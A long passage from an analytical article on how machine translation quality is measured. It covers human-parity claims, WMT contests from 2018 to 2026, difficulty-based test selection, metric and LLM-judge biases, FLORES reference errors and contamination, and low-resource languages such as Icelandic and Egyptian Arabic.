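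An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, then claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The table applies this test to preference counts without ties, treating the two translations as equivalent if raters would prefer the human one between 45% and 55% of the time. The second and third rows use the counts for meaning from Läubli and colleagues, and the other rows use invented counts.

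| Preferences for the human | Share | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 65.0% | 0.26 | 47.5–82.5% | not shown |
| 86 of 189 (single sentences) | 45.5% | 0.24 | 39.5–51.5% | not shown |
| 104 of 178 (whole articles) | 58.4% | 0.03 | 52.4–64.5% | not shown |
| 520 of 1,000 | 52.0% | 0.22 | 49.4–54.6% | yes |
| 2,080 of 4,000 | 52.0% | 0.01 | 50.7–53.3% | yes |

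The sentence ratings are compatible with both an even split and a clear preference for the machine, so they show neither a difference nor equivalence. In the last row, the difference is statistically significant but small enough to ignore. If two translations were equal, a study would need about 860 preferences to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence with this margin.

Microsoft's main comparison does fairly well by this standard. With at least 1,827 ratings per translation, the standard error of the gap between Combo-6 and the human translation is roughly 0.033 on the standardised scale. The gap was 0.017 in the machine's favour, with a 90% interval from about −0.04 to 0.07, which is within a margin of 0.1. But on one of the other samples the human translation led by 0.104, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.20, so that result would have failed. Across the three additional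 samples, the human translation led by an average of 0.07, about twice the standard error.

These rough calculations treat all ratings as independent, although three people rated each sentence, so the true intervals are probably wider. They still suggest that sample size was not the main problem with the parity claim. How the raters saw the translations and the origin of the source texts mattered more.

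### "Super-human" German and a Czech exception

WMT's 2019 contest addressed some of these criticisms. The organisers switched to original source texts and had raters go through each article in order, although raters saw one sentence at a time and couldn't look ahead. The raters were still crowd workers and machine translation researchers. They rated Facebook's system significantly above the human translation for English to German, and statistically level with it for English to Russian and German to English. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, report that their systems, large Transformers with back-translation, ranked first in all four directions they entered.

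*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) repeated the comparison on the first 20 articles in each language pair. Translators and other bilingual speakers saw the competing translations side by side and could consult the full source article.

For English to German, the translators' judgments did not reproduce the super-human result. They preferred the human version in 36.9% of cases and the machine version in 34.9%. The difference was not significant, so the result still met Microsoft's definition of parity. An equivalence test with the margin used above would narrowly fail to show equivalence, since the interval runs from 47% to 55.3%. For English to Russian, the translators preferred the human version by 42.3% to 34.4%, a significant difference.

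The German to English results show how a reference translation can distort human ratings as well as BLEU scores. WMT's raters had scored Facebook's machine output and a human translation by comparing each with a second human translation. The machine output was much closer in wording to that second translation. Its BLEU score against it was 35.9, compared with 21.9 for the first human translation. Toral's two translators judged against the German source instead, and they significantly preferred the first human translation to the machine output. The one non-translator preferred the machine output by 66% to 19%.

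The English-to-Czech case is harder to dismiss. At WMT 2018, raters scored a system from Charles University in Prague significantly above a translation by a professional agency. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, who built the system, then ran a stricter evaluation, reported in *Transforming machine translation* (2020). They gave raters the surrounding article, recruited six professional translators alongside non-professionals, and confirmed that translated source text did not explain the original result.

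| Professional translators' judgement | Machine better | Human better |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of meaning | 49% | 33% |
| Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Overall quality | 32% | 56% |

All three differences are significant. Even professionals who had the article in front of them judged that the system preserved meaning better than the agency had, but they preferred the agency's translation overall. Non-professionals rated the two about equal overall, apparently because they gave less weight to fluency. Whether the machine had reached parity therefore depended on which quality the raters judged and how much weight they gave it. The result also depends on the work of one agency, as with the Chinese references. According to the 2020 follow-up by Läubli and colleagues, raters at WMT 2019 scored the human translation significantly above the same Czech system's.

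### What professionals found when they marked errors

Freitag and colleagues ran a larger test of how the choice of raters affects results, using the leading systems of the 2020 contest. As the first section described, their professional raters moved a Chinese-to-English human translation from last place to above every machine. They also re-rated English-to-German translations, using both MQM error marking and a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table shows some of the ten translations they compared, including a paraphrased human version of the kind described in the previous section. Lower MQM scores are better.

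| Translation | WMT rank of 10 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku, best machine | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Online-A, weakest machine | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

On the same scale from 0 to 6, the crowd workers' averages span less than half a point, while the professionals' span 1.84. The professionals ranked the three human translations highest even on this simple scale, so their expertise accounts for much of the change. MQM widened the gap further. WMT's raters had ranked the paraphrase last, probably because it departs from the source's structure and is harder to check.

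The ranking of the machines also changed under MQM. WMT's crowd workers had ranked a Chinese-to-English system from DiDi second, but it came second from last under MQM, and the two rankings of all the systems were negatively correlated. The crowd workers' evaluation, which had made humans and machines look alike, was also unreliable for comparing machines.

Mistranslation was the largest source of machine errors. On English to German, the machines lost 4.3 times as many points to it as the human translators did. This conflicts with the Czech result, where the machine's strength was conveying meaning. The studies used different languages, systems and human translators, so both findings may be correct.

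### How much Microsoft had claimed

Hassan and colleagues had already limited their claim to a particular test set and particular human translations. They wrote that parity might not extend to other languages or subjects, and that it didn't mean the output was free of errors. In its press release, Microsoft (2018) referred to translating sentences from news articles and included the researchers' warning that machine translation was not solved. One of the team's leaders called the conditions a best case for the available data. A less careful post on the company's product blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (Microsoft, 2018), opened by announcing a system that translates Chinese into English "with the same accuracy as a human".

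Given these limits, worse performance on novels or contracts would not refute the claim. The objection about translated source text still applies, because it concerns the test set that Microsoft named. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk accepted that they had tested a different hypothesis from Microsoft's and that their result did not imply an error in the original study. The evidence still supports the narrow finding that crowd workers rating single sentences from this mixed test set found no significant difference, but not the broader conclusion that the system translated Chinese news as well as a professional.

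Translation systems have improved greatly since then, and at WMT25 raters placed some of them above the human reference. But claims of parity are still unsettled. In September 2026, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues wrote only that machine translation is sometimes claimed to have reached "layman human parity" in languages with plentiful data. They added that the public still considers it unreliable, possibly because a single critical failure is enough to destroy a user's trust.

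Average scores can hide such failures. When Freitag and colleagues broke down their English-to-German results by article, the human translations were consistently good, averaging about one minor error per segment. The machine translations were nearly as good on some articles and much worse on others, and the systems all tended to do badly on the same articles.

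## The WMT test sets of 2024 to 2026: too easy, then made harder

In 2024 most teams in the WMT contest built on large language models. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional raters, using ESA's scale from 0 to 100, found the best English-to-Spanish translations close to flawless.

Systems also scored near the top of the scale for other language pairs. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best WMT24 system for each language almost always received between 90 and 100 points. So did the best translation of each individual text, but that result overstates the systems' quality, because the highest of 11 to 19 noisy ratings will often be high by luck.

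For a benchmark to be saturated, its leading systems must be indistinguishable as well as high-scoring. WMT sorts entries into clusters and treats those in the same cluster as tied. Across the 11 language pairs of 2024, ESA produced 37% more clusters than the previous rating protocol with half as many annotations, so it was better at telling systems apart. In English to Russian, it still separated very few entries. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that on a sample of the texts, WMT's ratings put seven of eight entries in one cluster. The full set of ratings separated only one more entry, the human reference. Other scoring methods produced conflicting rankings. The systems may have been about equally good, or good in different ways that a single score doesn't capture.

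The texts were also short. The English test set had 997 segments, the passages raters score one at a time, and 531 came from social media posts. Those averaged fewer than 19 words and punctuation marks, so a system had few chances to make a mistake in each one.

### Estimating difficulty from the source text

The organisers wanted harder texts for 2025, but paying people to rate translations of thousands of candidate documents just to find them made no sense. They needed to predict which texts machines would translate badly before any had been translated.

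Proietti and colleagues define difficulty by its results. The difficulty of a text x for a system m and a target language l is the score that raters give to m's translation of x:

d(x, m, l) = human score of m's translation of x into l

The lower a system scores on a text, the harder that text is for that system, so a text with a score of 60 is harder than one with a score of 90. A difficulty estimator has to predict these scores from the source text, without seeing the translation.

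The estimator that did best, Sentinel-src, is a multilingual language model. Its developers trained it on source texts and human ratings of their translations from earlier WMT contests, but left out the translations themselves. Because the same text appears in the data with good and bad translations, the model learns to predict roughly the average score for that text. The developers originally built it in 2024 to measure how much of a translation's score a model could predict from superficial features of the source. Predicting scores from the source alone is a flaw in a quality metric, but it is what a difficulty estimator should do.

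Proietti and colleagues compared estimators by ranking the WMT24 texts twice for each system, once by predicted score and once by actual score. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and averaged it over systems and then over languages. They call the result difficulty estimation correlation (DEC).

| Method | DEC |
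|---|---|
| Upper bound for one score per text | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src, trained on data up to WMT23 | 0.182 |
| Translating with four models and scoring the results automatically | 0.177 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| Asking Command A, a language model from Cohere | 0.104 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.080 |
| Random guessing | 0.003 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |

Even the upper bound is low, because a text that is hard for one system or language may be easy for another and ratings are noisy. Sentinel-src reached about four fifths of that bound. Measuring a text's length worked better than asking a language model how hard the text looked.

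The texts that Sentinel-src rated as difficult included "City get a nice easy draw at home", a short sentence that is simple if the translator recognises it as football talk. It also rated headlines, complex constructions and indirect speech as difficult, and single words such as "Washington" as easy.

Sentinel-src tends to pick longer texts, since its difficulty estimates correlate with length at 0.66. Its estimates also matched the results of Gemini 1.5 Pro less well than average, so a test built from them could be easier for that model than for its competitors.

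Texts that are hard for machines are not always hard for people. The systems' scores correlated with each other at 0.15 to 0.22, but with the human translator's scores at only 0.11 to 0.14. Choosing test texts that are hard for machines should therefore lower machine scores more than human ones.

### WMT25

For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues scored every paragraph of each candidate document with a newer version of Sentinel-src, whose training data also included the WMT24 ratings. They averaged the scores for each document, kept the most difficult documents, and checked by hand that these were not merely garbled. For speech, they started with about 2,700 online videos per language, cut a 30- to 50-second clip from each, discarded 90% of the clips, and then dropped about two thirds of the rest by hand. They also limited English news to opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than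 event reporting.

They applied the method only to news, speech and social media, because they had too little text in the other domains. This allowed an informal test of the method. In 2024, raters found literary texts about as difficult as news and social media. In 2025, when the method was used to select the news and social media texts but not the literary ones, the literary texts were the easiest. But the English literary material was two chapters of one amateur story, which may have been easy to translate anyway. Speech was the hardest domain in both years, probably because automatic transcription had introduced errors, so part of its difficulty doesn't come from translation itself.

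The contest compared 60 systems. Teams submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translators. People rated translations in 16 language pairs, some with little training data, such as English to Maasai. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster in 14 of the 16. The estimator may have been biased towards an earlier Gemini model, which is a reason for some caution about that result, although nobody has shown that the bias carried over.

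Additional test suites showed weaknesses that an average score can hide. The best systems still struggled with non-standard input, complicated grammar, specialist terms and, in some languages, the choice of grammatical gender.

### When a machine ranks above the reference

The human reference was in the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs at WMT25, compared with 7 of 11 in 2024. The two contests covered different languages, so the drop is not clear evidence of a trend. In nine of the 2025 pairs, at least one machine scored significantly higher than a human translation, on texts that the organisers had partly selected to be hard for machines.

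The comparison is with one commissioned translation, and the quality of such translations varies. WMT relies on sponsors who use different agencies. In 2024 the organisers checked the references with an LLM judge before the contest. The Russian agency improved its work after seeing the scores. The Hindi agency insisted that its translations were flawless, but human raters later placed them in the third cluster, so a machine could beat the human translation for that pair without being especially good.

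Raters' preferences also matter. In the 2018 Czech results, professionals preferred the machine for meaning and the agency for fluency. ESA combines meaning and fluency into one score. A translator who restructures a sentence for the reader may lose points to a system that follows the source closely, as the human paraphrase did in 2020. For the English-to-Russian data from WMT24, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports that machines had overtaken the human reference specifically on accuracy, which is a narrower result than overall superiority.

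The test conditions can also favour human translators. For Czech speech at WMT25, the translators worked from transcripts that people had corrected against the video. The systems received uncorrected transcripts and had to use the video to get anything more accurate.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scored the WMT26 entries. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while machine translations that people had corrected averaged 1.3. These averages come mostly from different language pairs, but in the two pairs with both kinds, the corrected version ranked first and the one written from scratch ranked fifteenth. The corrected versions may have ranked higher because they were more polished, since few translators produce their best work in a first draft. The judge may also be biased toward text that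 began as machine output. Human ratings are needed to tell these explanations apart.

When a machine translation beats the reference, therefore, particular raters have preferred it to a particular professional translation of uncertain quality. It may still be much worse than a careful translation revised for publication, but the reference is no longer the upper limit for machine translation.

### First by the metrics, lower with people

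In each contest, the automatic metrics overrated a system. In 2024 it was Unbabel-Tower70B, which came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking. It used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many candidate translations and picks the one closest to the rest, as measured in this case by COMET, a metric the organisers also used in their ranking. In the human evaluation, it reached the top cluster in 8 of 11 pairs, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 9.

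The gap was larger in 2025 for Shy-hunyuan-MT, which nearly swept the automatic ranking but fell well short of the best systems with human raters. Tencent had trained it on metrics similar to those in that ranking. It was still a strong system and led the category with restricted training data, where it reached the top cluster in 10 language pairs.

The organisers had warned of this when they released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They said the ranking might be biased towards systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and that human ratings would replace it.

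Developers can also run into this problem without trying to win a ranking. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere trained a translation model. In one stage, the model learned from the scores of an LLM judge. Accuracy improved, but translations into several languages with less data got worse because the judge was weak in those languages. The average over 14 languages stayed at about 80%. The developers needed another stage of training to fix the weaker translations.

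Before 2026, automatic metrics also affected the human results because they helped decide which systems the raters saw. A system with good but unusual translations could drop out before anyone read them. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system.

### WMT26

The WMT26 findings paper, which Kocmi and other organisers published in October 2026, is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" means that raters see several translations of a text together, so they can notice an error in one by comparing it with another. "Dynamic" means that the organisers adjusted the sampling during the evaluation. According to WMT, weaker systems would gradually appear less often, leaving raters more time for systems of similar quality.

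The task also became broader. Each text came with instructions, such as using a formal voice, following a glossary, keeping a file format like JSON intact, or reproducing the stretched spelling and slang of a social media post. Failing to follow them counted as an error. This gives strong systems new ways to fail, but it also means a lower score may no longer reflect worse translation.

*In the Blind* (2026) counts 23 human rating campaigns and 48 systems in the published data, with 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major. Many of those errors came from small models or languages with little data, so the total is weak evidence about the best systems. One of the 48 entries, PseudoRef, was a set of references that a program had assembled by choosing among machine translations. The organisers entered it so that raters would judge the reference along with the other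 entries.

The human ratings can also be used to test how well automatic methods order the systems. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the results for eight priority language pairs. On a measure of agreement with the human ordering, where 1 is perfect, the judge running on Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924, the much simpler chrF 0.890, and the 2022 version of COMET 0.862. These scores are probably high partly because WMT26 rated everything from leading models to small ones, and the 2019 results showed that almost any metric can identify a very bad system. On individual passages the judge had a larger advantage over chrF, scoring 0.736 to chrF's 0.601.

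Agreement across all 48 systems doesn't guarantee agreement on the best ones. Tencent scored newer models on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs with two automatic methods, TransRubric and GEMBA. TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, while GEMBA uses an OpenAI model. All the models in the table reason before answering, except Tencent's own Hy-MT3.

| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
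|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small model | 60.7 | 61.4 |

Both methods put the small model far below the rest, so WMT26 is not saturated for the field as a whole. Near the top, the order depends more on the method. Gemini 4 Argon leads Hy-MT3 by 1.5 points on one and trails it by 1.9 on the other. The two highest scores on TransRubric went to models from the developers of its two judges. These models also lead on GEMBA, so favouritism by the judges cannot fully explain the result, but their lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is smaller on GEMBA.

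HardMTBench, which two of Hy-MT3's core contributors helped to create, contains long Chinese and English passages that require specialist knowledge. Even so, the largest and smallest Hy-MT3 models both score higher on it than on WMT26. By TransRubric, the largest scores 88.9 on HardMTBench and 85.6 on WMT26, and the smallest scores 76.4 and 70.6 respectively. The gap may be because WMT26 covers many more languages, but the largest model's high score still limits what HardMTBench can reveal about strong Chinese–English systems.

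### How nearly solved is "nearly solved"?

The most direct evidence that WMT26 is harder comes from Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, who had people rate one system on both WMT24 and WMT26 and counted the segments with at least one major error. They conclude that WMT24 is "nearly solved" for languages with plenty of data. The last column of the table, calculated from their WMT24 figures, gives the chance that a ten-segment document contains a major error if errors occur independently.

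| Language | WMT24 | WMT26 | Ten-segment document, WMT24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% | 89% |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | 93% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% | 78% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | 55% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | 72% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | 79% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | 97% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% | 49% |
| Chinese | 14.4% | 18.1% | 79% |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | 82% |

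The error rate rose in seven of the nine languages, barely changed in Italian and fell by a third in Korean. Harder English texts should cause more errors in every language, so the Korean result suggests that something else also affected the rates. Kocmi and colleagues mention several possible causes: the evaluations took place in different months, with somewhat different raters and different competing systems, and the labels on the rating scale had changed. They argue that the new labels would have had little effect on how raters marked major errors. A change of raters could have had a large effect, since two groups of professionals have differed sixfold in the number of errors they marked in the same translations.

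Segment length could matter even more. WMT24's English segments averaged about 38 words and punctuation marks, while WMT25's averaged about 120 words. Longer segments have more places for an error, so at WMT24's error rate per word, a segment three times as long would contain a major error about 40% of the time. If WMT26's segments are close to that length, its texts could be easier per word despite the higher percentage. WMT26 has about twice as many segments per domain as WMT25, so its segments may be shorter, perhaps 50 words if the amount of text is similar. At that length, the expected rate would be about 20%, which would account for roughly half of the increase.

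The comparison comes from Cohere, which develops translation systems and so has an interest in the result. Kocmi, the paper's main author, has interests too, because he organises the WMT contest, as the paper discloses, and helped to develop the difficulty estimator. Calling WMT24 solved suits Cohere, because its new model, North Small Translate, ranks higher on WMT26. On WMT24++, a version of the 2024 test with more languages, a learned metric scores the model at 80.6, slightly below DeepL, Google Translate and Cohere's own earlier model. On WMT26, an LLM judge puts it ahead of all three, with 83.6 against 68.2 for Google Translate. Both the test and the metric changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the texts alone. The error counts are less open to this objection, because they come from human raters and concern a different system.

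Taken at face value, the counts don't support "nearly solved" as a description of translation. A rate of 15.8% is roughly one segment in six. Raising the share of segments without a major error to the tenth power gives the chance that a whole document is free of them:

1 − (1 − 0.158)¹⁰ = 0.82

Ten segments is about the length of a WMT24 news article, which averaged 8.8. On this estimate, about four out of five such articles would contain a major error. The true share is probably lower, because machines do well on some articles and badly on others, so errors are not independent. If the errors were completely concentrated in a few documents, the share could be as low as 16%. Even for Portuguese, the language with the best results, the chance of an error per document would be 49% if errors were independent.

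The comparison includes no human translation, so it's unclear how far these rates are from a professional's. The tested system also wasn't the best available. The phrase is easier to defend as a description of the benchmark, because when five segments in six have no major error, most of the raters' work produces no information about which system is better.

Developers have the same problem with training data. Cohere found that after its first stage of training, the model already translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error. Training on more random texts would have improved it little, so the company looked for documents on which an early version of the model failed, much as contest organisers now look for difficult test texts.

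Ordinary text still causes many translation errors. Tencent analyzed 5,000 samples from real use of its previous model, Hy-MT2, and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of the translations and an omission or addition in 21.2%. Hy-MT3 reduced the share with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%.

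## Languages with little data: FLORES and the lower half of the WMT tables

The nine languages in Cohere's comparison all have large amounts of text online. Kocmi and colleagues at the company also call WMT24++, which covers translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, mostly "solved" by the best systems. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found much the same for Chinese. They ran 22 systems on the Chinese-to-English part of FLORES-200, the most widely used multilingual test set, and an LLM judge gave the top five scores between 94.6 and 95.1 out of 100.

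People speak about 7,000 languages, and an average over a few dozen of the largest reveals little about the rest.

### What FLORES-200 contains

Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) project released FLORES-200 in 2022 as an extension of FLORES-101. The earlier set contains 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, the children's library Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professional translators translated each sentence into every language in the set, and reviewers checked the results. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), a translation had to score above 90% for quality to be included. FLORES-200 covers about 200 languages, including Samoan, Asante Twi and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Other researchers have since added more languages under the name FLORES+.

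Because FLORES has the same sentences in every language, researchers can test any pair in either direction, which gives more than 40,000 combinations. But all the text was originally written in English, so a test from Twi into French starts from a translation. WMT stopped using translated source text in its news tests in 2019.

Researchers often score FLORES with chrF++, which compares the output with the reference in runs of up to six characters and up to two words. P is the average share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's runs that occur in the output:

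chrF++ = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to recall (R) than to precision (P), so missing content lowers the score more than added content does. A translation with P at 0.6 and R at 0.4 scores 43 out of 100, while one with P at 0.4 and R at 0.6 scores 55. Counting characters suits languages that attach many endings to a word, because a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit.

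### Faulty reference translations

A translation score means little if the reference translation is wrong. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 FLORES+ sentences. The researchers then calculated two quality scores. The sentence score gives each sentence 3 points if it is correct, 2 if it has a minor error, 1 if it has a major error and 0 if it has a critical error, and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. The word-based score subtracts weighted errors in proportion to the length of the text.

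| Language | Correct sentences, of 50 | Critical errors | Sentence score | Word-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40.0 | 70.9 |

In one Jinghpaw translation, a sentence about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement became one about people being told to organise the houses that blocked the road. Some of the English was also hard to translate. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted word for "pit stop", or for "spring", since the region doesn't have four seasons.

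The comparison with the 90% threshold is only approximate, because the FLORES-101 developers did not explain their formula in detail and Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own. Twi passes on one of their scores and fails on the other. Each language had a single annotator, so some of the errors may be matters of convention. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors, and a recurring complaint was about an invisible character that keeps letters from joining, which writers use inconsistently. But the 50 Jinghpaw sentences had 13 critical errors, which differences of convention can't explain.

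These faults can give the worse system a higher score. Meta's NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 13.95 BLEU from Jinghpaw into English on FLORES+, but 2.29 on recorded folktales and other narratives. After Taguchi and colleagues trained it further on similar narratives, it scored 12.95 on the narratives and only 5.48 on FLORES+. Its score also rose from 16.66 to 18.09 on a separate set of dialogues, a better check because the narratives resembled the new training data. Someone choosing between the two models by FLORES+ would have picked the one that was worse on both narratives and dialogues.

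Taguchi and colleagues also showed that copying names from the English sentence earns some BLEU without any translation. This criticism is weaker because the average score was 0.29, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Test sentences in the training data

FLORES has been public for years, and some developers have trained on it. The documentation of Bloomz, an older multilingual model, lists FLORES among its training data, and the model had memorised the reference translations. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, its scores from English into those three languages were close to zero.

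A model that has memorised a sentence in one language also scores higher on language pairs it never trained on. Bloomz had no training in Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few languages, because something in the source, often a name, triggered the memorised translation. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a Llama model on FLORES pairs with English on one side. BLEU rose for most pairs without English, by up to 16 points, while COMET scores, which reflect meaning more than wording, fell for most of them.

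This doesn't show that current models have memorised FLORES. The original Llama model showed little sign of it, and memorisation is hard to detect. Replacing all the names in the source lowered Bloomz's BLEU by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered Llama's by about 10, because the reference still contained the old names.

Accidental copies of test sentences in training data are spread unevenly across languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search for the opening words of FLORES sentences in training data whose compilers had tried to exclude those sentences. The search found no matches for 72% of 208 languages, but 7,155 for Samoan. A benchmark can therefore be clean in most languages and badly compromised in one, and an average across languages would hide the problem.

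### BOUQuET

Meta designed a newer test set, *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), to avoid several of these problems. Linguists wrote 250 sentences in each of seven languages (French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish) instead of collecting English text from the web. The sentences form paragraphs and include dialogue, social media comments and instructions. Translators can work from whichever of these languages they know best, which helps with a language like Guarani, whose speakers are more likely to know Spanish than English. Meta initially kept 522 of the 1,750 sentences hidden.

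The text is deliberately simple so that non-experts can translate it. That makes it easier to add languages, but the test may also saturate sooner in languages with plenty of data.

By March 2026 BOUQuET covered 275 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare Meta's new translation models with 12 others, grouping languages by how much data exists for them. The table gives chrF++ scores for the larger of the new models, for Meta's NLLB-200 from 2022, and for Google's Gemma 3.

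| Model and direction | High | Medium | Low | Very low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual MT, into English | 65.1 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 21.6 |
| NLLB-200, into English | 61.5 | 52.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, into English | 65.3 | 51.3 | 34.8 | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| Omnilingual MT, from English | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| NLLB-200, from English | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
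| Gemma 3, from English | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |

Scores for translation from English are hard to compare across columns because chrF++ behaves differently in different languages. Scores for translation into English avoid this problem, since the output is always English and the references are the same sentences. The new model's score for translation into English still falls from 65.1 in the high group to 27.6 in the very low group.

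In the last column, all 16 models scored between 8.2 and 14.3 when translating from English. This is stagnation rather than saturation, and scores this low may reflect little more than shared letters, names and numbers.

The same Omnilingual model scores much higher on FLORES+ for languages with little data. Its score into English for the very low group is 48.3, compared with 27.6 on BOUQuET. The difference probably comes from the choice of languages, since the NLLB project built FLORES-200 around the languages it meant to support. Memorised sentences may also contribute. Harder sentences in BOUQuET are an unlikely explanation, because the model's scores for the high group are almost identical on the two tests (64.6 and 65.1).

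### Icelandic and Estonian: a clear human lead

For WMT25, people rated translations into several languages with less data. The table gives average ESA scores out of 100 from the contest's findings. Rater agreement is the correlation between raters who scored the same texts, where 1 is perfect. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all of these languages except Bhojpuri.

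| From English into | Human reference | Best machine | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 63.2 | 0.69 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.3 | 0.53 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.7 | 0.85 |

The human reference led the best machine, Gemini, by 9.9 points in Icelandic and 4.3 in Estonian, and both leads were statistically significant. (The text of the findings gives the Icelandic lead as 20 points, but the results table does not support that.) The raters for both languages were experienced translators. The second-best system also trailed Gemini by about nine points in Icelandic and six in Estonian, so neither test was close to saturated.

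A shortage of data is only one possible reason for a human lead. The quality of the commissioned translation matters too, since the human reference also won in Japanese, by 3.4 points, and lost to Gemini by 5.5 points in Serbian.

Automatic judges were less reliable for these languages. Before the contest, Kocmi and colleagues had two LLM judges score the references. Cohere's Command A rated the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, and the Estonian one 12 points lower. Cohere had not optimised Command A for either language. Human raters later ranked each reference alone in first place.

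For Icelandic, the automatic ranking also excluded the online translator ONLINE-G from the human evaluation, although ONLINE-G came first in a separate test of European legal terms, in which GPT-4.1 came tenth.

### Egyptian Arabic: fluent output in the wrong variety

Far less text exists in Egyptian Arabic, the everyday speech of Egypt, than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents across the Arab world. The organisers report that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic instead.

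That probably explains the most extreme failure of automatic scoring in the contest. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first in the automatic ranking, a score of 3.2, and gave the next three systems 1.4, 3.2 and 3.7. Two of the five automatic scores behind the ranking came from learned metrics that compared the output with the Egyptian reference, and two came from LLM judges that received the name of the target language. Only the fifth had no information about which variety the translation should be in. A fluent, accurate translation into standard Arabic could apparently still earn a high score.

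Tuning can worsen the disagreement between automatic and human rankings. Human raters gave Cohere's Command A a score of 74.0 and a version that Cohere had adapted for the contest 34.6, even though the adapted version did better in the automatic ranking. In Czech and Italian, the adapted version did better with human raters too, so the adaptation had not damaged translation in general.

The raters seem to have scored the text 3.2 because they treated the wrong variety of Arabic as a near-total failure. This would also help explain their very high agreement, because the difference is easy to spot. Many Egyptians read standard Arabic, so the low score doesn't mean they would find the text incomprehensible. GPT-4.1 finished only 1.5 points behind the human reference, so a 2025 model could produce good Egyptian Arabic.

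### Maasai: a tie that measures nothing

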